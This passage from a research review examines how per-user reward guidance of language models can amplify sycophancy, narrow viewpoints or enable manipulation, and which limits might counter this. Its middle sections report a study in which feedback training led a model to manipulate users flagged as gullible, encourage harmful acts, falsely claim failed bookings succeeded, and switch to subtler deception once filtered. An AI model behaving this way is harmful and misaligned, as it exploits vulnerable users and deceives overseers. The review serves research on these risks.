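Many products would probably use a profile and a reward together, and their effects could compound. Suppose a model endorses a false claim 22% of the time, and a profile raises this to 29%. If the user's reward is higher by 1 for endorsement, then at β = 1 the rates become 43% without the profile and 53% with it. The profile's effect grows from 7 points to about 9, and the profile and reward together more than double the original rate. This calculation assumes that the profile doesn't change the reward gap, which nobody has tested.

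### The missing comparison

A direct test would ask one base model the same questions under four conditions: no guiding reward, a pooled reward, the user's own reward, and another user's reward. It would apply each reward at several strengths.

The difference in agreement between the pooled reward and no guide would show how much agreement comes from what people like in general. The difference between the user's own reward and the pooled one would show how much personalization adds. Interpreting that second difference requires a comparison with another user's reward, like the mismatched profile in SycoDrift. If the user's own reward and a stranger's both produce more agreement than the pooled reward, by the same amount, the cause is probably something common to rewards learned from a few choices, such as larger errors, and not the user's particular taste. If only the user's own reward increases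 agreement with that user's claims, the system has learned something about the person that makes it more sycophantic toward them.

SycoDrift would be a good source of questions, but it lacks claims that are simply true, so a reward that made the model contradict everything would score very well. The test should include such claims and also count unjustified disagreement. It should also measure how much people like the answers, since a reward that reduces agreement would be of little use if nobody liked the results.

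If the guidance strength β is the same for everyone, a personal reward could look more sycophantic than the pooled one merely because its weights are larger. To make the comparison fair, the researchers could adjust β until each reward moves the output equally far from the base model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Alternatively, they could use best-of-N, where the size of the weights makes no difference.

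Results should be reported for each user, because an average can hide rewards that push in opposite directions. But detecting small differences for one user takes many answers. If a model agrees inappropriately about 30% of the time, 100 answers per condition are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 18 percentage points or more. Detecting a 5-point difference takes roughly 1,400 answers per condition, which is realistic for the whole group but not for each user.

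Generating the text would be feasible. Three strengths for each reward would require ten runs, or about 33,000 answers if each run used all of SycoDrift's questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded nearly 600,000 in their personalization study. It would be harder to find people who have made enough choices to learn a reward from and who also hold mistaken beliefs that the questions could address. Community Alignment has some participants with more than 200 choices each, but it contains little information about their beliefs.

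A finding of no effect would also be hard to interpret. Since personal weights barely improved predictions on that dataset, a guide built from them might leave agreement unchanged because it had learned nothing. The test would need to include simulated users known to like agreement, much as Eldagla and colleagues used artificial preferences to check their own method. If the guide didn't make the model more agreeable even for these users, the test would be too weak to support any conclusion about real ones.

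## Can personalization narrow people's views or be used to manipulate them?

Suppose an assistant has learned that a user favors rent control. It might leave out the arguments against rent control, so the user sees fewer viewpoints. The user might then become more convinced, or might not change at all. The assistant might also push the user toward whatever opinion earns good ratings or suits the company that runs it, which would be manipulation. Each of these three worries needs its own evidence, though people often treat them as one.

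### Do people see fewer viewpoints?

Selective exposure is the habit of seeking information that supports one's existing views. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues published an early experiment on whether language models encourage it. People who searched for information with a language model asked more one-sided questions than people who used an ordinary search engine, and a model that shared their opinion made this worse. Some of the narrowing therefore came from the users' own questions, which favored what they already believed.

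A model can also give up its own side of an argument. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) gave each of 266 people in the US one of 50 everyday controversies, such as whether parents should track their children with GPS. One group debated the question for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to oppose their view. A second group debated a version whose prompt also contained their demographic details, a self-description and their stated opinions. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view.

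On a five-point scale, people's positions moved by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalized one, but these differences were not significant. The standard chatbot's position moved by 1.19 points and the personalized one's by 1.48. The distance between person and model shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7 in both chatbot groups, and the model usually ended up near neutral rather than on the user's side. Participants noticed that the model had moved closer to them but underestimated how much.

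The evidence is weak for Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that personalization amplified the shifts on both sides. The difference between the two chatbots is 0.29 points with a standard error of about 0.17, so it could be chance. The model also started near the opposite end of the scale from the user, so almost any movement brought it closer. The model's retreat is large, though, and depended little on the kind of argument the user made. Logical arguments, emotional appeals and personal stories each preceded a shift in the model's position about 40% of the time.

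This retreat happens because the model reads what the user writes, so it could occur with or without a reward guide. In-context personalization can also narrow practical advice, as the missing suggestions in PRISK showed. A reward guide could narrow answers in another way. Suppose a question has four reasonable viewpoints, the base model is equally likely to answer from each, and a user's reward is 1 for one viewpoint and 0 for the others. At β = 1, the favored viewpoint appears in 48% of answers and each of the others in 17%. Over ten such questions, the user has an 85% chance of seeing a given unfavored viewpoint at least once, compared with 94% without guidance. At β = 3, the favored viewpoint appears in 87% of answers and that chance drops to 36%. Best-of-16 could raise the favored viewpoint's share to 99%.

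Separate rewards could ease Gârbacea's worry that a shared model makes people's opinions more uniform, because different users would see different viewpoints. But each user would see fewer of them.

### What does flattering advice do to people?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* gives the best evidence that an agreeable assistant affects people's judgment. The researchers first measured how agreeable 11 widely used models were. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases on average.

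They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic AI on these ratings, compared with the critical one.

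| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the whole story and already had an opinion. Even there, one conversation made participants feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

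Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from a human instead of an AI changed these effects. Participants trusted the sycophantic AI 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from criticism making people feel less in the right, rather than flattery making them feel more so. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, but didn't check whether anyone made up with the other person. The AI flattered everyone in the sycophantic group, whatever their tastes, so the experiments tested flattery rather than personalization.

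*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of personalization itself. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about relationships. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a long survey. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful, but this happened equally in all three groups. In a test of over-reliance, people with a personalized chatbot accepted no more of its impossible suggestions than people with the unpersonalized one.

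After the first session, personalization had made people less inclined to take the chatbot's advice, by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in both personalized groups. The version with summaries had none to use on the first day, so its instruction to personalize was the likely cause in that group. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones, and five days may be too short for others to develop. It also didn't measure whether the personalized answers were more flattering. Together, the two studies suggest that what an assistant tells people is a greater concern than whether it knows who they are.

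### Models that learn to target susceptible users

Flattery can develop into manipulation if a model learns that misleading people gets it better ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round of training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct held conversations with these users, and another language model rated its answers as the user would. Training then made conversations like the best-rated ones more likely and conversations like the worst-rated ones less likely. The next round started from the resulting model.

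The researchers chose situations in which a bad answer might please the user. Some users wanted encouragement for a harmful plan, some were undecided about a risky decision, some asked about politics, and some wanted to book a trip or a restaurant while the booking tool was broken. The original model behaved well in almost all of these situations, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and violence, endorse extreme political views, and say that failed bookings had succeeded. In one conversation, it told a chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before an important review was a great idea.

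In a further experiment, only 2% of the users who came for emotional support rewarded harmful answers. The model had notes on each user, which described these 2% as gullible and the rest as independent. It learned to give harmful answers to the gullible users and to behave normally with everyone else. One user admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage and offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

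Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before. Adding ordinary safety data hardly reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve the test scores. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. With the broken booking tool, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

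The researchers designed these artificial users to reward harmful answers, and the notes made the susceptible ones unusually easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues reply that their result matters as long as a small share of real users give such feedback. This is plausible because people do reward flattery, and a user who can't see that a booking failed has no reason to complain. The experiment shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens with real feedback.

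### What changes when the weights stay fixed

A reward guide starts from the same base model for every answer, so its effect doesn't build up as it does under repeated training. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand, and a susceptible user's reward is 3 higher for that answer than for a good one. At β = 1, guidance raises the rate to 2%, and it stays there. If developers instead trained the model to match the guided output, and repeated the procedure from each new model, the rate would be 2% after the first round, 29% after the second and 89% after the third. This calculation is an idealized version of the experiment, in which initially rare behavior became common within a few rounds.

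But stronger guidance has the same effect as more rounds. At β = 3, the guide reaches 89% immediately. A fixed base model therefore offers little protection if the guidance is strong.

Personal rewards also make targeting easier. The model that Williams and colleagues trained had to learn which users were susceptible. With a separate reward for each user, a susceptible user's choices directly produce weights that favor harmful answers for that user only, so nobody has to identify who is susceptible. Testing the base model can't reveal the problem, because the harmful preference is in the user's weights.

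A reward guide is probably safer in one respect than training the model on user ratings. When users were undecided about a risky decision, training taught the model to persuade them to take the risk, because those who did were happier later in the conversation and gave better ratings. A reward that predicts how much a user will like a single answer doesn't include such later effects, though one learned from ratings of whole conversations might.

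### How a user's reward and preferences could reinforce each other

A system in everyday use would probably update a user's weights as the user makes more choices, but those choices would be between answers that the old weights had already shaped. Akbulut and colleagues cite research that raised the concern that recommender systems shape people's preferences instead of adapting to them.

A simple model shows when this could become serious. Let w be the amount by which a user's reward for agreeing with a false claim exceeds the reward for correcting it. If the base model agrees with the claim 30% of the time, the share of guided answers that agree is

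p = σ(βw − 0.85)

because −0.85 is the log-odds of 30%. Now suppose that seeing more agreement makes the user like it more:

w = w₀ + k(p − 0.3)

Here w₀ is the user's preference when using the base model without guidance, and k measures how strongly that preference follows what the user sees. If k is 1 and the user sees agreement 10 percentage points more often than the base model would provide it, their preference for agreement rises by 0.1. The system then refits w, steers the model to match, and changes the user's preference a little more.

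Take a user who barely prefers agreement, with w₀ = 0.1 and k = 1.

| Guidance strength | Agreement at first | Agreement once the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 32% | 33% |
| β = 5 | 41% | 95% |

The loop makes almost no difference at β = 1, but at β = 5 it turns a slight preference into near-constant agreement. After one trip around the loop, any small change in w produces a further change k · β · p(1 − p) times as large. If this factor is below 1, the changes shrink and die out. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, this always happens when k · β is below 4.

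Nobody has measured k for a reward guide. The experiments on flattering advice give some reason to think k is above zero, because people who received flattery trusted the AI more and wanted to return to it. But people can want to return after one conversation without developing a stronger taste for agreement, and some may tire of being agreed with.

A loop can cause problems even if the user's taste never changes. When 30% of answers agree with the user, 42% of randomly chosen pairs contain one answer that agrees and one that doesn't. When 95% agree, fewer than 10% of pairs contain both kinds. The system then learns very little about whether the user still wants agreement, so a mistaken or outdated weight can persist for a long time.

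### Does tailoring a message make it more persuasive?

To manipulate users, an operator would need the system to change their minds in a direction they didn't choose. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. Before and after the conversation, they rated their agreement with a statement on the issue from 0 to 100.

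One of the methods was a form of best-of-N, in which a reward model chose among 12 or 20 replies at each turn. The researchers trained the reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion. This made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to 9, which made it roughly as persuasive as GPT-4o. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the gain was only 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the reward model helped less here because these models' replies varied less.

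They also tried three ways of personalizing the arguments. The first added the person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, the second fine-tuned the model on personalized conversations, and the third gave personal information, including age, gender and party, to the reward model that picked the replies. Together these added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval: 0.22 to 0.64), which is little compared with the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points.

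This is the closest existing test of whether a personalized reward can make a model more persuasive without changing its weights. Unlike a user's own reward, the reward in this test predicted changes of opinion instead of what people would like, and it used facts about each person instead of their past choices. Selecting replies for persuasion also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models.

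Other experiments disagree about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings as conflicting. In one study it cites, messages matched to a person's psychological profile were clearly more persuasive, while in another, personalization had only small effects. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also lists results on both sides, including one in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. The results may differ partly because researchers compare tailored messages with different alternatives. Tailoring can easily improve on a bland message, but it adds less to a generic message already full of evidence.

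In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) gave 407 people a fictional problem they had no prior opinion about and had an AI assistant argue against an expert's recommendation. The results suggest that people are more likely to side with the assistant than with the expert, even without personalization. Features that changed how persuasive the assistant was had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it when making a decision.

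### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people talk about whatever they like. They built a chatbot with features like ChatGPT's and gave registered voters from three US states four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

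One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
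|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point change in support was well within the margin of error. Some of the 21 points would probably have faded. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month.

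Covert persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention. This was even though the researchers chose a topic that touches on jobs and money, and made changes after five weeks to encourage more conversations about economics. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations suggested many openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but they didn't change their minds more. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with 54 words about basic income in a typical covert conversation compared with 212 in the open debate.

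People in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers.

These results are reassuring about secret instructions on a single political issue. They are less informative about personal rewards, because the chatbot argued against what people believed, whereas a user's own reward would more often favor what the user already believes. A reward can also affect every answer, not just answers on one topic. Eight weeks of one-sided agreement might have a larger effect than eight weeks of occasional disagreement, or it might have no effect on people who were already convinced.

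Velez and colleagues also took 437 messages that had opened covert conversations and generated new replies to them under the instructions for open persuasion. A public, pooled reward model scored the covert replies 0.41 standard deviations higher than the open ones. A reward learned from a user's choices would probably also count against open persuasion, which would give the user some protection. But if an operator added a reward for changing the user's mind, the two rewards together would favor the arguments that the user was least likely to resent.

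## How can a user's reward be limited so that the model still corrects the user?

In the running example, a base model endorses a false claim 30% of the time, and guiding it with the reward of a user who likes agreement raises this to 54%. A good limit would bring that rate back down while keeping the short answers or friendly tone the user chose. Researchers have proposed several limits, some with proofs and some with experiments, but none of the experiments used a separate reward for each user.

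### Letting the reward affect only style

A developer can apply a user's weights only to features of style, such as length, formatting and vocabulary, and use the same weights for everyone on all other features. Barreto and colleagues expect that developers could easily add hand-made features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality, and the shared weights could apply to these. Users would lose little for now, since the evidence that separate rewards help is strongest for style.

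This limit works only if the style features are unrelated to agreement. Suppose a warmth feature scores endorsing answers 0.5 higher on average than corrections, because it's hard to contradict someone warmly. For a user with a weight of 2 on warmth, endorsing answers then get a reward 1 higher on average. The endorsement rate rises to 54%, even though no feature measures agreement.

Learned features, which may mix several qualities, are the most likely to cause this. But even a hand-made feature such as word count can affect what the user learns. Suppose 80% of the base model's long answers about a medicine mention a dangerous interaction, but 30% of its short ones do. If a user's reward raises the share of short answers from 40% to 64%, the user will see the warning 48% of the time instead of 60%.

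Developers could penalize agreement by comparing each feature's scores for answers that endorse a false claim with its scores for answers that correct it, then subtracting the difference from the endorsing answers' scores. In the warmth example, they would take 0.5 off the warmth score of every endorsing answer, which lowers its reward by 1 for the user with a weight of 2.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

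Shapira and colleagues worked out how large such a penalty should be. They subtract an amount λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false claim. (Here λ is a penalty, not the guidance strength.) Under the steering formula, this divides the multipliers of those responses by exp(βλ). The rate of endorsement stays at the base model's level if endorsing and correcting responses end up with the same average multiplier, so the right penalty is

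λ = max( 0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀) )

where m₁ is the average multiplier of the endorsing responses before the penalty, and m₀ is that of the correcting ones. If the reward already favors correction, the penalty is zero.

At β = 1, the user whose rate rose to 54% has m₁ = 2.718 and m₀ = 1, so the penalty is ln 2.718 = 1. Every response then has a multiplier of 1, and the rate returns to 30%.

Many other changes would also prevent the increase, but Shapira and colleagues proved that this one stays closest to the fully steered output, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. All endorsing responses to a prompt lose the same amount of reward, so the penalty doesn't change which corrections the user likes best. Someone who prefers short, warm answers will still tend to get short, warm corrections.

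The required penalty λ can depend on the guidance strength β. For the user who generally prefers corrections but loves one endorsing response in ten, the penalty is 0 at β = 0.5, 0.07 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 2. A developer who increases β therefore has to recalculate λ.

The formula also leaves the base model's own sycophancy in place. The penalty would have to be about 2.35 to bring the rate in the example down to 10%.

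Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and the penalties might not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that prevents endorsements from increasing on average across many false claims. When each user has a separate reward, a developer shouldn't average over users as well. Suppose one user's reward favors agreement by 1 and another's favors correction by 1. A shared penalty of 0.21 keeps the average rate of endorsing false claims at 30% across the two users, but the model still endorses the first user's false claims 49% of the time.

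The harder problem is detecting that the user's claim is false and that a response endorses it. If the system also applied a penalty of 1 to responses that endorse true claims, a base model that confirms a true claim 95% of the time would do so only 87% of the time for a user with no preference either way. To detect endorsement, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the base model's internal activity. They warn that any such detector will make mistakes, particularly when an answer endorses a claim only softly, and that guidance may exploit those mistakes.

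The answer that calls the link between vaccines and autism "complex and still debated" is a soft endorsement. Suppose the base model openly endorses a false claim in 27% of its answers and softly endorses it in another 3%, which the detector misses. If the user's reward favors agreement by 1 and open endorsements carry a penalty of 1, the share of soft endorsements rises to 8% at β = 1 and 38% at β = 3. The penalty cancels the reward for open endorsements but not for soft ones, so stronger guidance makes soft ones more common.

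Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the responses chosen by best-of-N sampling less sycophantic. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector, and that the more important question is whether doing so preserves the other benefits of learning from people's preferences.

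### A limit that a strong preference can't outweigh

If a developer sets the penalty to 1 and a user's reward favors agreement by 3, the system still endorses the false claim 76% of the time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes LARA, a method that avoids this by letting the developer choose a limit and then finding the penalty that meets it.

LARA uses one model to score a response's reward r and another to score its cost c, meaning how harmful it is. The aim is to get the highest reward while the average cost stays at or below a limit τ. Lagrange multipliers, a standard mathematical tool, turn this into a single corrected reward:

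r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

To find λ, the system has the base model write several responses to each of a small set of prompts. It scores the responses and uses the scores to estimate the average cost under guidance with a given λ. The average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search quickly finds the smallest λ that meets the limit. The base model doesn't have to write new responses during the search.

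The researchers tested LARA on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. They trained the reward on human judgments of helpfulness and the cost on human judgments of harmfulness. With best-of-N, LARA's penalty brought the average cost to the limit. Smaller penalties left the cost above the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness more than the limit required. The pattern was the same with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

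They also compared LARA with other methods on 1,024 test prompts. According to separate reward and cost models, best-of-N with LARA's penalty had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the base model fixed. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under the same kind of limit, did better still. Token-level guidance made the answers both less harmful and less helpful than the unguided model's.

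GPT-4o mini, used as a second judge, rated best-of-N's answers about the same with no penalty, with LARA's penalty and with a much larger one. The researchers point out that its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness were closely correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models), so it may have been rating general quality. That is plausible, but the reward and cost models might also be sensitive to differences that matter little to a reader.

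The researchers built LARA to prevent harmful answers, not sycophancy. To adapt it, a developer could set the cost to 1 when a response endorses a false claim and 0 otherwise. If the limit is the base model's average rate, the result is the same as Shapira and colleagues' average penalty. A lower limit would also reduce the base model's own sycophancy. The developer would have to repeat the search for each user and whenever a user's weights changed. For the user whose reward favors agreement by 3, the search would find a penalty of 3. If all users share the same features, the system could store the feature scores of the sample responses, so each new search would take little computation.

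Several weaknesses would remain. The calculation applies to complete responses, so the penalty is only a reasonable guess for token-level guidance. The penalty can also be wrong if users' questions differ from the sample prompts. The researchers suggest repeating the estimate on resampled prompts and choosing a penalty near the top of the resulting range, but they didn't analyze this. The limit also applies only on average. If one in ten of a user's false claims was about vaccines, an assistant could endorse all of those and 20% of the rest and still meet a 30% limit.

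A stricter option is a veto, which under best-of-N could mean discarding every candidate that a detector flags and choosing the user's favorite from the rest. No reward can outweigh a veto, but a strong reward will favor whatever the detector misses, much as the model that Williams and colleagues trained turned to subtler manipulation when a filter removed its lies. If 3% of the base model's answers are endorsements that the detector misses, a set of 16 candidates will include at least one of them 39% of the time.

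### Weaker guidance, especially for new users

A cap on the guidance strength β needs no detector. If the base model endorses a false claim 30% of the time and the user's reward is 1 higher for endorsing it, keeping β below 0.44 holds the rate under 40%. But the cap weakens every preference equally. If the base model writes brief answers 40% of the time and a user's reward is 1 higher for them, that user would get brief answers 64% of the time at β = 1 but only 51% at the cap.

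The cap also has to apply to the user's weights, for example by requiring them to add up to 1, as LoRe does. A moderate cap may have little downside in practice, since answers got worse under strong guidance in tests of ARGS and PAD.

Developers can also reduce the personal part of the reward while the system knows little about the user. For example, they could set the user's weights to

w_u = w_shared + n / (n + 20) · δ_u

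where n is the number of choices the user has made and δ_u is the fitted difference between this user and everyone else. The personal part then has a third of its full effect after 10 choices and three quarters after 60. Take the user who likes warmth but whose ten choices couldn't separate warmth from agreement. If the shared weights are neutral about agreement, the mistaken gap of 1 shrinks to a third, and the rate of endorsement rises to 37% instead of 54%.

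Some evidence supports starting this way. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal weights fitted to five choices gave slightly worse predictions than the shared weights alone. Gârbacea recommends that a system act conservatively when unsure of a preference, and ask instead of guessing. Tolety and colleagues want models to learn "when not to adapt", with the preferences of the wider population or expert knowledge as an anchor.

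Falling back on the pooled reward can still encourage sycophancy, though. The three pooled rewards that Shapira and colleagues tested favored the user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This limit also protects users only from errors in estimating their taste. Someone who really does prefer flattery will keep choosing it, and the system's estimate of that preference will become more certain.

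### Switching the reward off for some questions

If an assistant could recognize questions where accuracy matters most, it could ignore the user's reward there. A developer could follow Gârbacea's scheme for deciding what to personalize. Style, tone, format and level of expertise can be personalized. Value-laden topics, emotionally charged situations and vulnerable users require safeguards, such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm other people should be handled the same way for everyone.

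A language model could label each message before the assistant answers, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues labeled claims. Suppose it recognizes 90% of false factual claims, and the user's reward raises the assistant's endorsement of such claims from 30% to 54%. Switching the reward off for the claims it recognizes would lower the average to about 32%. At β = 5, the reward alone would raise endorsement to over 98%, and switching it off for recognized claims would lower that to 37%.

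This assumes that the labeler's mistakes are random, but they are more likely where the claim is hard to spot. "Help me write a toast to my sister, who was wise enough not to vaccinate her children" is a request for creative writing, and "My chest has felt tight since lunch, can you shorten this email?" is a request for editing, though both include a health claim. Stakes can also change mid-conversation, so the system would have to check every message. It can't rely on the base model to become more careful by itself when the stakes rise, since in SycoDrift a profile increased agreement as much on high-stakes claims as on medium-stakes ones.

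Switching off the whole reward would also give people long answers to factual questions when they have asked for short ones. Keeping the weights for style and ignoring the rest would be better, although short answers may still leave out warnings.

The more basic problem is that the risk is greater for questions that aren't factual. Tolety and colleagues rate the risk of sycophancy as lowest for objective questions, higher for ambiguous ones, where a model can emphasize whatever suits the user, and highest for subjective ones, where subtle sycophancy is hard to detect or correct because there is no correct answer. Turning the reward off for factual questions leaves it on for most questions about relationships, politics and the user's own work.

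### Letting users see and change their weights

Gârbacea argues that people should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about their preferences, and that the preferences they state should override the learned ones. This could reduce flattery, because people may choose flattering answers without wanting a flattering assistant. A user who sees a large weight on agreement might set it to zero.

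Users first have to be able to understand the weights. Barreto and colleagues expect a weighted sum to be relatively easy to interpret, but a user wouldn't know what "feature 4: 0.7" means, and an automatic label such as "warmth" can hide the fact that the feature also rewards agreement.

*Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (Hwang, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) instead stores preferences as plain sentences, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. As new evidence arrives, a language model merges repetitive sentences, resolves conflicts and drops beliefs that no longer hold. When the system also kept summaries of earlier conversations, it did better than training on the raw histories in all nine combinations of model and task, by up to 10%. The sentences go into the model's prompt and guide its training rather than forming a reward guide, but the results show that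 a readable record of preferences needn't make personalization worse. A reward guide could use such a record too, since PAD already predicts user weights from a short description.

Some products offer simpler controls. After withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, OpenAI announced more personalization features to give users greater control. That December, it let users set ChatGPT's warmth, enthusiasm, and use of emoji, headers and lists each to "More", "Less" or "Default" (Çıtak, 2025, *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*). These settings are almost entirely about style, though making the model warmer could also make it agree with users more.

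Tolety and colleagues suggest letting people choose how much the model personalizes its answers and see contrasting views next to a personalized answer. They note that the default setting would then be important, presumably because many people would never change it.

User control depends on people noticing the problem, and they often don't. In the experiments on flattering advice, many participants described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair". People who enjoy agreement may also leave the weight unchanged or increase it.

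### How much protection does the base model offer?

If the base model hardly ever endorses false claims, a reward has little agreement to amplify. The table shows how low the base model's rate of endorsing false claims must be for the guided model's rate to stay below 5%.

| How the system applies the reward | Highest safe base rate |
|---|---|
| Guidance with β × reward gap = 1 | 1.9% |
| Guidance with β × reward gap = 3 | 0.26% |
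| Guidance with β × reward gap = 5 | 0.035% |
| Best-of-16, with every endorsement ranked above every correction | 0.32% |

Claude 4.6 Opus's rate of 0.2% in SycoDrift would be low enough for all but the strongest guidance in the table, but it is an average over many claims. The model might endorse every claim once in 500 answers, or it might always endorse one claim in 500 and never the others. The reward could do little harm in the first case, but in the second the base model offers no protection on the claims it gets wrong.

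A low rate of false answers also does little to prevent slanted ones. A base model may write ten accurate answers about rent control that emphasize different evidence, and a reward can keep selecting the ones that suit the user. Barreto and colleagues hold that an accurate and ethical base model leaves mostly style to choose from. Their view is therefore better supported for questions with a correct answer than for contested ones. The safeguard can also work against a user who wants more criticism, since guidance can't easily produce corrections that the base model almost never writes.

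### Who decides on the limits?

All these limits require someone to decide how much agreement is too much. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues object in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (2024) that a few developers and researchers usually dictate such norms, which can exclude or underrepresent whole groups. Their earlier paper, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), criticizes technology companies for prescribing definitions of values that are inherently subjective. It also describes a "tyranny of the crowdworker", which is worse because developers rarely document whose preferences their models follow.

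They propose a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements, in which people can personalize a model only within bounds set by countries or international bodies and by organizations. Limiting sycophancy would be left mostly to the organizations, because governments are unlikely to regulate how much a chatbot praises bad work. But a company that sells an assistant has a reason to set loose limits. Tolety and colleagues point out that personalization discourages customers from switching to a competitor. People in the experiments on flattering advice were also more inclined to return to the AI that flattered them.

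Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization". Behavior that affects other people or the accuracy of information should be the same for everyone, while behavior that mainly affects the user can vary. She wants the boundary to be set through open deliberation that people can contest, as in a legal system, but doesn't specify who would take part.

The boundary between what should and shouldn't be personalized is not always clear. Gârbacea lists emphasis alongside style and tone as suitable for personalization, yet perspective sycophancy is largely a matter of emphasis. Advice about a quarrel can also affect people other than the user, since flattering advice made people less willing to apologize to someone else. Gârbacea adds that users should encounter diverse viewpoints and have their beliefs challenged, and proposes maximizing satisfaction subject to a minimum level of diversity, which someone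 would still have to set.

Critics also worry that nobody can hold a company accountable for an assistant that behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea replies that shared limits and personal variation are compatible. Reward factorization makes this reply more convincing, because all users share the same features. LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so the reward gap between two answers is largest for a user who puts all their weight on one feature. With six features, an auditor could find the largest possible gap between any two answers by testing six imaginary users, one for each feature, instead of millions of real ones.

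A harder objection to answer is that a company would be paternalistic to refuse adults an agreeable assistant, since they can already choose friends and newspapers that agree with them. Gârbacea, who defends people's right to define their own preferences, replies that autonomy also includes being able to form and revise them. She adds that many people would rather not be trapped in a filter bubble, and that a system could learn this preference too. Tolety and colleagues respond to the related view that users will notice sycophancy and leave. They argue that one person often can't tell helpful personalization from reinforced bias, and that employees may have to use whatever model their company provides. They also point to social media, where optimizing for engagement encouraged echo chambers even though users could choose what to read.

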